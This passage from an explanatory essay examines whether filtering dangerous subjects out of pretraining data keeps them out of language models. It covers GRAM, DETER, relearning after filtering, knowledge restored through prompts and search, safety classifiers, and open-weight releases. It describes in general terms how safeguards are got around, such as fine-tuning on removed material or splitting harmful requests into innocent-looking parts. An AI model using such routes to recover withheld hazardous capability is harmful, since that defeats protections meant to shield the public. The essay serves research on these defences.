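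GRAM adds a small module to each layer for every sensitive subject. The layer's output is the sum of the active parts:

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here *E*<sub>1</sub> is the core, which is always on, and each other *E*<sub>i</sub> is a module for one subject. The switch *m*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on a virology text, the core and the virology module are both on, and the module always learns from the text. When the model trains on ordinary text, a randomly chosen module is sometimes on too, so that the core learns to work with or without it.

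Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general weights as frozen while the model reads sensitive text, but the experiments were less strict. In the main one, sensitive text also updated the general weights half the time. Roland and colleagues explain that updating these weights more often makes the model better at the sensitive subject but leaves more of that knowledge outside the module.

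They report results as a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 on a subject means the model predicts text about it as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. The ideal ratio is 1 for subjects the model should keep and 0 for those it should lose.

In a first experiment, they trained a small model on children's stories and gave each of four topics its own module. With the module for alien encounters switched on, GRAM scored 0.99 on that topic, the same as a model trained with the other three topics filtered out. On stories about deadlines, a topic neither model was supposed to know, GRAM scored 0.61 and the filtered model 0.65.

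Those last two numbers show how well a model can learn to predict stories on one topic from stories on others. The filtered model had read no stories labelled as being about deadlines, but it predicted them as well as an ordinary model that was 65% of the way through its training. Most of what makes such a story predictable, including grammar, common words and typical plots, appears in other stories too. Prediction scores can therefore stay high when a whole topic is missing from the training data, and the 65% figure doesn't measure what share of the facts the model knew. Because GRAM aims to imitate filtering, it can't be expected to do better than filtering does.

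The second experiment used models with 800 million weights and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised code. Sensitive text made up about 1% of the training data. Each module could be switched on or off, so one training run gave 16 versions of the model. Switching a module off removed knowledge of its subject about as well as filtering that subject out of the training data, and general performance stayed close to that of a model trained on everything. When the researchers labelled only part of the sensitive text, GRAM removed this knowledge far better than filtering did.

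They also trained models of up to 5 billion weights. The gap between having knowledge of a subject and lacking it widened with model size for both GRAM and filtering.

The tamper-resistance test was limited to about half a million tokens of further training per subject. Roland and colleagues expect that much more data or computing would partly recover the knowledge, even from filtered models. Anthropic says that nobody has tried GRAM at the scale of leading models, that none of its own production models use it, and that it may never adopt it.

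Neither GRAM nor selective gradient masking has been tested on recombination. If general biology goes into the core and virology into a module, the core still holds any premises that general biology supplies. Absorption could help by drawing what the model learns from unmarked texts on quennel towards the weights reserved for Tarrow cloth. But deleting those weights would then also remove ordinary knowledge of quennel, which the developer hoped to keep. GRAM would at least limit this loss to users without access to the module.

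### Training against a subject

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found a use for the documents that a filter removes. They trained models on web pages from which they had filtered medicine, again as a stand-in, and interrupted the training every 50 steps for one step in the opposite direction. In that step, the model read some of the most medical of the removed documents and became worse at predicting them:

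$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(x_{\text{medical}})$$

The multiplier *c*, usually 5, sets the strength of the suppression. This is the simplest form of the method; the researchers used a more elaborate optimiser and kept separate records for the two kinds of step, because shared records did far more damage to biology. Their filter removed the documents that made up the most medical 20% of the tokens, and the suppression steps used only the most medical 5%.

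The table compares methods on models with about a billion weights. The middle columns show how much worse each model was at predicting correct answers than a baseline model trained on everything. The last column shows how many tokens of training on medical papers it took for each model to predict such papers as well as the baseline.

| Method | General knowledge | Biology | Medicine | Medical tokens to catch up |
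|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| DETER | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

All four methods harmed biology much more than general knowledge, as expected if medicine and biology share facts. DETER was the most selective, doing about 7 units of damage to medicine for each unit to biology, compared with 3 for either kind of filtering and 4 for RMU. Its effect also extended to medical papers and exam questions that were not used in the suppression.

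The model needed 20 times as much further training as the one with document filtering alone. The smallest model needed only three times as much, so the advantage may grow with model size. But 2.09 million tokens is just 0.01% of the model's pretraining tokens, which Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge is little in absolute terms. On medical questions, DETER also lost its lead over token filtering by the end of the longest runs.

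Filter errors matter more with this method. If the filter wrongly flags a page of ordinary biology as strongly medical, the model loses the page and may also be trained against it. The researchers haven't measured how sensitive DETER is to such errors, and they caution that results for medicine may not carry over to hazardous subjects or to larger models.

DETER might make recombination harder, because it discourages the model from predicting medical text in general, including conclusions it could have worked out. It might equally teach the model not to state such conclusions while leaving it able to derive them. Scores that measure how well the model predicts text and ready-made answers can't distinguish these two outcomes.

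### A model can owe nothing to the removed documents

Suppose a developer had a perfect filter and could prove that the trained model contained no trace of the dangerous documents. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, examine what such a proof would establish. They treat training as a process that draws a safe dataset *D*<sub>S</sub> and a harmful dataset *D*<sub>H</sub> independently, removes the harmful one, and produces the weights Θ from the rest. The weights then reveal nothing about the harmful dataset:

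$$I(D_H;\,\Theta) = 0$$

This follows because the weights depend only on the safe data and on random choices unrelated to *D*<sub>H</sub>. But the equation is about a particular sample of documents, not the subject. Rosati and colleagues note that safe data can still support the harmful task.

For Tarrow cloth, suppose *D*<sub>H</sub> is 20 pamphlets that a web crawler happened to collect out of a much larger number. A model that wasn't trained on them has no information about which 20 were collected or what mistakes they contained. It could still use what it had learned about quennel to deduce the answer that all 20 pamphlets contain.

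The paper's main conclusion is that measuring the information in a released model can't guarantee that the model will be slow to learn a dangerous subject. One simple model in the paper holds no information about the answer but learns it in a single training step. The paper also shows that training can hide information without removing it. In its example, a model with one weight, starting at zero, trains on a label that is either +1 or −1 and then on neutral examples with the label 0. With a step size of 0.5, the first example moves the weight to +0.5 or −0.5, and each neutral example halves it. After three neutral examples, the weight is ±0.0625. The model's prediction is then close to the zero an untrained model would give, but the weight's sign still shows with certainty which label was used.

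These are mathematical constructions, and they don't show that real filtered models learn quickly. However, Rosati and colleagues also tested the *Deep Ignorance* models and found that the filtered model's advantage under further training could disappear or reverse. These runs were much shorter than O'Brien and colleagues' longest, so they don't overturn the earlier result, but they weaken the inference that a model which relearns slowly must have lacked the information. That inference is one of the main arguments that filtering removes knowledge more thoroughly than unlearning.

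### Whole fields and narrow topics

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) surveyed the evidence in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* and concluded that filtering out entire fields of science or engineering can give a model durable safeguards, but filtering out narrower scientific topics or simple habits such as toxicity does not.

This pattern fits the idea that a model can infer a missing answer from related facts. Removing a whole field removes most of those facts, while removing a narrow topic leaves the surrounding field intact. But the pattern rests on few studies. For narrow topics, the survey cites only Wei and colleagues, who found a faint signal about viruses in a filtered DNA model. Several of the survey's authors, including its first two, also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, one of the main successes it cites.

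Other differences between the studies could also explain the pattern. Casper and colleagues report that one team found filtering ineffective for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, and they suspect details of the method matter. Developers often don't disclose how much data they removed or how much computing they used for filtering, which makes comparison difficult. In cybersecurity, removing a whole field may not be an option, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

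The survey lists as an open question whether models can in practice develop unsafe capabilities from harmless data that has passed a filter. It cites *Connecting the Dots* as one reason to take this possibility seriously, and calls for experiments on how realistic changes to training data affect leading models.

GRAM could reduce the training needed for a first experiment, because one training run gives two versions of a model, one with a module on and one with it off. Researchers could start with the Lisp module, which raises no safety concern. They could switch it off and ask the model what short Lisp programs do, letting it reason in writing before it answers. If it answered correctly, and a search of the core training data found no explanation of Lisp, it would have inferred the answers from other programming languages. Researchers could conclude little from a failure, because the models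 are so small.

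## Should developers still filter if models can reason and search?

In January 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic (and is not the Wei of the BioRiskEval study), explained on X why the company had not adopted pretraining filtering as its defence against chemical and biological weapons. His post started an argument about how good the evidence on filtering is and how much a model's knowledge from training matters once the model can reason at length and look things up.

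### Anthropic's reasons

Wei granted that filtering has an advantage that is hard to get from other safeguards. If a model knows almost nothing about a dangerous topic, it matters much less whether someone gets past its refusals or steals its weights.

But he wrote that removing only very specific information, such as material directly about chemical and biological weapons, had relatively little effect on what models could do in those areas. Broader filtering gave mixed results. More research might have improved them, but he thought better results would probably have required removing so much biology and chemistry that models became much less useful for science. Anthropic wasn't sure the reduction in risk would justify that loss.

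Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with tools and rely less on what they learned in training. He said Anthropic had tried to filter "this kind of data as well", but this had not given it enough assurance against misuse. (It is unclear whether he meant search results or training data.) The company preferred its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen requests and answers, because it could adapt them to different threats and update them when people found new ways around them. He did not rule out filtering for other purposes. For example, models might lose little useful knowledge if developers removed papers on AI control, the study of how to supervise models that may work against their developers.

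None of the reasons Wei gives is that models infer the missing answers. Filtering may have had small effects because the filter missed documents, the tests rewarded guessing, or the models recombined what was left, and he did not say which. His point about tools concerns information that a model looks up rather than infers.

The post can be reconciled with the positive results that Chen and colleagues published from the same company in August 2025, although some readers thought it contradicted them. In that experiment, the model lost about a third of its above-chance score. A researcher looking for a promising method could call that loss a success, while a company that needs confidence that its model can't help build a weapon could call it small.

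### O'Brien's reply

Kyle O'Brien, first author of *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed Wei's account but said people needed more evidence before changing their minds about filtering in either direction. He asked how far dangerous abilities had fallen compared with harmless knowledge of related subjects, and whether Anthropic had used a simple word list or several stages of filtering. He also asked whether the tests resembled textbook questions or long practical tasks written by experts, and whether Anthropic had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

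He also asked what had replaced the removed documents. In his own team's work, adding extra general biology in their place had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. If Anthropic did not do something similar, it may have overestimated how much filtering damages scientific knowledge. Wei's post doesn't give enough detail to answer any of these questions.

O'Brien also suggested a way to avoid some of the trade-off. A developer could pretrain one model on filtered data and then make two versions of it. More than 99% of users would get the filtered version. The developer would train the other version further on the removed documents and limit it to registered users, such as biologists. GRAM, the method that puts sensitive subjects into removable modules, aims for a similar split within a single model. Neither approach would stop the public version from using dangerous information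 it found by searching.

His strongest objection was that Anthropic's reasons for relying on classifiers don't apply to a company that publishes its models' weights. Anthropic's models run on servers that Anthropic or its partners control, so classifiers can screen every request. O'Brien and colleagues had argued in 2025 that suppressing knowledge after training is plausibly effective only when people can reach the model solely through interfaces that the developer monitors.

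### Do better models fill the gaps?

In a forum discussion of Wei's post, a commenter suggested that filtering may make less difference as models become better at generalising, because they can infer the missing parts from what they do know. Wei had not given this explanation. Somebody replied that it was plausible but had "seemingly no evidence" behind it, and another participant answered that a good argument counts as evidence too.

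No published study has shown that larger filtered models recover more of a removed subject by inference. Other experiments make the idea believable, since models can combine separately learned facts and do so far better when they write out their reasoning. But the clearest trend with size goes the other way. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that the filter's effect on how well models predicted medical text grew with model size, though that measure doesn't let models reason before answering.

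Another commenter argued that a sufficiently intelligent model could work out existing dangerous technologies from first principles, because people once did. That is true in principle, but those people could test their ideas in laboratories.

A reader of O'Brien's original announcement of *Deep Ignorance* had argued that ordinary text, such as news reports, fiction and accounts of related experiments, may contain "shadows" of the removed knowledge, so rebuilding it might take much less originality than inventing it did. For Tarrow cloth, a shadow might be a novel in which a sailor jokes that the weavers' sails come home a different colour. A model could learn from the joke that the sails change colour, but it would still have to work out why.

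### Knowledge that returns through the prompt

A model doesn't have to infer missing knowledge if someone supplies it. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues argue in *UnUnlearning* (2024) that no method of removing knowledge from a model's weights can therefore fully control what the model does. They count everything available to a model as its knowledge, including the prompt and any documents it can retrieve.

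"UnUnlearning" divides knowledge into axioms, which are basic facts, and theorems, which the model can build from them. In its example, anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A cat that is also big and striped is a tiger, and something big and striped that gallops is a zebra. Suppose a developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger. The model still knows what a cat is, and it keeps "big" and "striped" because it needs them to recognise zebras. If a user explains in the prompt that a tiger is a big, striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again. Removing "big" and "striped" as well would prevent this, but would make the model worse at recognising zebras.

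Shumailov and colleagues call the return of removed knowledge "ununlearning" and write it as

$$M(\hat{X}) \approx \hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X})$$

Here *M* is the original model, *M̂* is the model after unlearning, and *X̂* stands for inputs on the forbidden subject. With a suitable prompt, *M̂* gives roughly the same answers to these inputs as *M* does.

The argument also applies to filtering, because the best result unlearning could achieve is a model that was never trained on the forbidden material. The paper reports no experiments, but the open-book results from *Deep Ignorance* support the argument.

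Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to screen a model's inputs and outputs. They don't present this as a complete solution either. Whether a request is harmful can depend on its context, and users can split a harmful task into several requests that look innocent. A malicious user may even learn from a refusal which answers are worth looking for elsewhere.

### Separate tests for retrieval and inference

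In the tiger example, the user supplies a definition and the model supplies the rest, so the answer is partly retrieved and partly inferred. Other cases involve only retrieval or only inference. The table shows four ways a model could answer the question about Tarrow cloth after a developer has removed every document that stated the colour.

| What the model can use | What it has to do | Suitable test |
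|---|---|---|
| An article that states the colour | Read the answer | Open-book questions |
| A prompt that says the weavers use quennel | Recall what salt water does to quennel, then combine the facts | Questions that supply only part of the evidence |
| Its weights alone | Find both facts in memory and combine them | Closed-book questions with time to reason |
| A search tool that reaches only ordinary pages on weaving and dyes | Find both facts online and combine them | Search in a library that does not contain the answer |

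Removing sources from the training data doesn't prevent any of these, but the right response depends on the test results. If a hosted model succeeds only when it has the article, its developer could block such articles from its search results. This wouldn't help if the model can answer from its weights alone or by combining harmless pages that the block would let through. A closed-book test has to exclude search completely, because otherwise a correct answer might have come from a page that the researchers overlooked.

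Tests of retrieval also need a comparison with people who have a search engine but no model. If the answer is on a public website, these people may do just as well. *Deep Ignorance* argued in a footnote that models with search tools were likely to offer limited extra help because people could use the tools themselves. O'Brien (2026) has since said that he relied too much on what chatbots could do in the summer of 2025. He can code but says he still gets "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that automate his experiments. A model that can find, select and apply information may similarly give a lot of help to someone who could have found the same pages without it.

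A commenter on Wei's post thought search might make filtering redundant. Once a model can look up dangerous information, the developer needs a monitor, or a model that won't misuse its tools, and a developer who has either of these doesn't need the filter. This would follow if monitors never failed. If they sometimes do, filtering can still reduce the number of harmful answers that get through:

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{model can produce it}) \times P(\text{monitor misses it})$$

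Suppose a monitor misses 1% of harmful answers, and filtering leaves the model able to produce only 30% of the harmful answers it could otherwise give. The share of those original answers that gets through falls from 1% to 0.3%. This calculation assumes that the two failures are unrelated, which is optimistic, because a skilled attacker may be better at both evading the monitor and supplying the documents that the model lacks.

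### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic sets separate thresholds for a model's ability to help make known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and to help develop novel ones (CB-2). According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a hosted model released in September, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

Anthropic (2026) describes CB-1 on its Transparency Hub as the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons. CB-2 concerns much more expert users. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a slightly earlier model, describes CB-2 as letting a well-resourced team replace the extremely specialised expertise needed for a novel weapon. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among recent policy changes, so the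 definition isn't fixed.

Opus 5.5 fell short of CB-2. Expert testers found that it struggled to produce original ideas and sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it relied on abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users without expertise in the subject did not notice. Anthropic concluded that the model couldn't substitute for scarce human experts.

CB-1 and CB-2 separate known methods from new ones, which is different from separating memorised knowledge from inferred knowledge. A method is new if nobody has used or described it before, whereas a model has to infer a method if its own training documents don't state it. Every Tarrow weaver may know that the cloth turns green, but a model that has never read this still has to work it out. Filtering therefore turns a known answer into one the model must infer. Conversely, a new method might consist mostly of memorised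 steps, with only one that nobody had tried before.

A model below CB-2 might therefore still be able to re-derive a known method after filtering. Opus 5.5's difficulty with new ideas suggests that it would find this hard too, but re-deriving a method is probably easier than inventing one, because the method is already known to work and ordinary texts may contain traces of it. But the model's unnoticed errors could be a bigger problem after filtering, because it would have no memorised answer to correct them against.

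CB-1 also covers help of any kind, including explaining a document or working out why something went wrong. A filtered model could score at chance on closed-book questions and still give that help to a user who already had the document. To show that filtering had kept a model below CB-1, a developer would have to test it both with and without documents and search tools.

Neither threshold shows how a model reached its answers. To find out, Anthropic would have to run the same evaluations on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model, which would be slow and expensive. MCNAIR noted that the company depends on evaluations that take a lot of human work, and knew of no automated CB-2 test newer than an RNA design task from May 2026.

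### Hosted models

When the model is hosted and the weapon is already known, classifiers are a reasonable main defence because they can catch an answer wherever it came from. The developer can also adjust them for each model. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 broad safeguards that limit access to dual-use research biology, but gave a narrower set to Claude Sonnet 5.5, which it judged well below Opus 5.5 in the abilities needed for new weapons.

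These safeguards also make models less useful to scientists. When classifiers flag a biology request to Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, a different model handles it. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards* reports that Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules and cut these transfers by about 85% in testing. Requests involving virology, toxicology or molecular design still go to another model, so Fable 5 remains unavailable for some professional research and drug development.

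But the developer can make exceptions to safeguards. If Opus 5.5's safeguards hold up an organisation's biological research, the organisation can apply to a verification programme, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). A developer that filters can't make such exceptions unless it also has a version of the model with the missing knowledge.

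Narrow filtering still has some use for hosted models. Wei worried that broad filters would make models less useful and that narrow ones would achieve little, but narrow filters also do little harm to a model's usefulness. Anything they remove stays out of reach even if a classifier fails or someone steals the weights. OpenAI seems to have chosen narrow filtering for GPT-4o, a hosted model whose pretraining data it filtered for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material.

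Narrow filtering helps less against new weapons, because no document describes them. To stop a model from inventing one, a filter would have to remove much of the science the invention depends on. For a general-purpose hosted model, restricting who may use it for advanced biology does less harm to other users than removing that science.

Broad filtering makes more sense for models with a narrow purpose. Sarah Edwards, a British MP quoted in a reply to O'Brien, asked at a parliamentary hearing in October 2026 why developers need to train models on everything when the public sector may want them for very specific tasks. A model that processes tax forms, for example, would lose nothing useful if its developer removed all virology from the training data.

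### Open weights

Filtering matters more for open-weight models, whose developers can't rely on classifiers. OpenAI said it filtered the training data for gpt-oss, an open-weight model released in August 2025, by reusing GPT-4o's filters (quoted in Goldman 2025, *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*).

How much OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss achieved is unclear. O'Brien acknowledged in 2025 that OpenAI's negative results with filtering were hard to reconcile with the positive ones from his team and Anthropic. The filter may have missed too much, or a more capable model may have needed fewer sources. Outsiders would need an unfiltered version of gpt-oss to find out.

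The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, removed cyber-related data while developing Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish by 4 November 2026. Moonshot published results from an internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, on which the model scored 81.0% and a similar version without the safety measures scored 90.5%. Kimi K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor. Nobody outside the company has verified the results.

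The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model kept about nine-tenths of its score. This result is only loosely comparable with *Deep Ignorance*. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot removed material from a middle stage of training and from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. The filter may therefore have left relevant documents in the earliest and longest stage. Cybersecurity also depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately kept. A good programmer can often find a flaw by reading the code, without having studied hacking.

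O'Brien has become more pessimistic about filtering and now calls it insufficient for open-weight models, because attackers can train a model on the missing material or put it in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* had already reported these weaknesses, but he worries that its account was too optimistic about filtering. He writes that aggressive filtering may work for a time but "won't hold up as model capabilities improve". He wants developers to work on tamper resistance, so that open-weight models can't learn dangerous subjects later or reason about them when given the relevant text.

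His new position is compatible with his reply to Wei. An open-weight developer should still filter out documents about known weapons, because filtering takes few resources and makes misuse harder. But the developer shouldn't treat a low closed-book score as sufficient reason to release the model. People can keep a downloaded model for years and connect it to better search tools than existed when its developer tested it. If the model can already help experts with new weapons, a narrow filter won't change that, and the more important decision is whether to publish the weights.

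### An experiment that could inform the decision

Settling the dispute about inference requires an experiment that gives filtered models a fair chance to reason. Researchers could choose a set of results from a harmless technical subject, such as textile dyeing, making sure that some of them follow from general chemistry. They would then train three versions of each model: one on all the data, one without the documents that state the results, and one that also lacks the chemistry needed to work them out.

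All three versions would need the same further training, on problems from other subjects, to write out long chains of reasoning. The researchers would have to filter that material too, because developers often include text written by other models, as Anthropic did for Opus 5.5. Text from a model that could produce the removed answers could easily contain them.

The test would mix deducible questions with arbitrary ones and offer no options to choose from. The models would answer once immediately and once with time to reason, but without a search tool. For a model with *N* weights that may write up to *T* tokens, the retained share would be

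$$R(N,T) = \frac{F(N,T) - B(N,T)}{U(N,T) - B(N,T)}$$

where *U* is the score of the unfiltered model, *F* is the score of the model without the stated answers and *B* is the score of the model that also lacks the chemistry. Using *B* as the floor allows for lucky guesses and for some of the documents that the filter missed.

Suppose that on the deducible questions the three models score 70%, 15% and 10% when they answer immediately. The retained share is (15 − 10) / (70 − 10), or about 8%. With time to reason, they score 80%, 50% and 10%, so the share rises to (50 − 10) / (80 − 10), or about 57%. If the retained share stays close to zero on the arbitrary questions, inference explains the rise better than missed documents do. With 500 questions of each kind, chance would typically move a score of 50% by about two points, so a difference this large would be clear.

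Repeating the test at several model sizes would show whether the forum commenter was right. If the retained share on deducible questions stayed low as models grew, narrow filtering would look like a lasting protection against closed-book answers. If it rose steadily, developers could estimate the size at which the protection would stop working and avoid relying on it for larger models. Separate runs with a search tool and a library of harmless documents would measure how much more the models could deduce when able to look up the premises.

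The cost would be manageable for a company or a well-funded institute. One participant in the forum discussion estimated that it costs about $20,000 to train a model with 6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, and that the cost grows in proportion to both numbers. At that rate, three versions each of models with 1, 7 and 30 billion weights would cost

$$3 \times \frac{1+7+30}{6} \times \$20{,}000 = \$380{,}000$$

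before the reasoning training and any failed runs. O'Brien said in January that EleutherAI and another group, Geodesic Research, wanted to study how the effects of filtering change with scale but lacked the computing power.

Even the largest of these models would be much weaker than Opus 5.5, and three sizes give little basis for predicting a trend. Textile dyeing may be easier or harder to reconstruct from general science than a hazardous subject, so researchers should repeat the experiment with several harmless subjects. If the results varied widely, a developer would need to know how closely the science left after filtering was connected to the hazardous subject before estimating how much the filter would protect.
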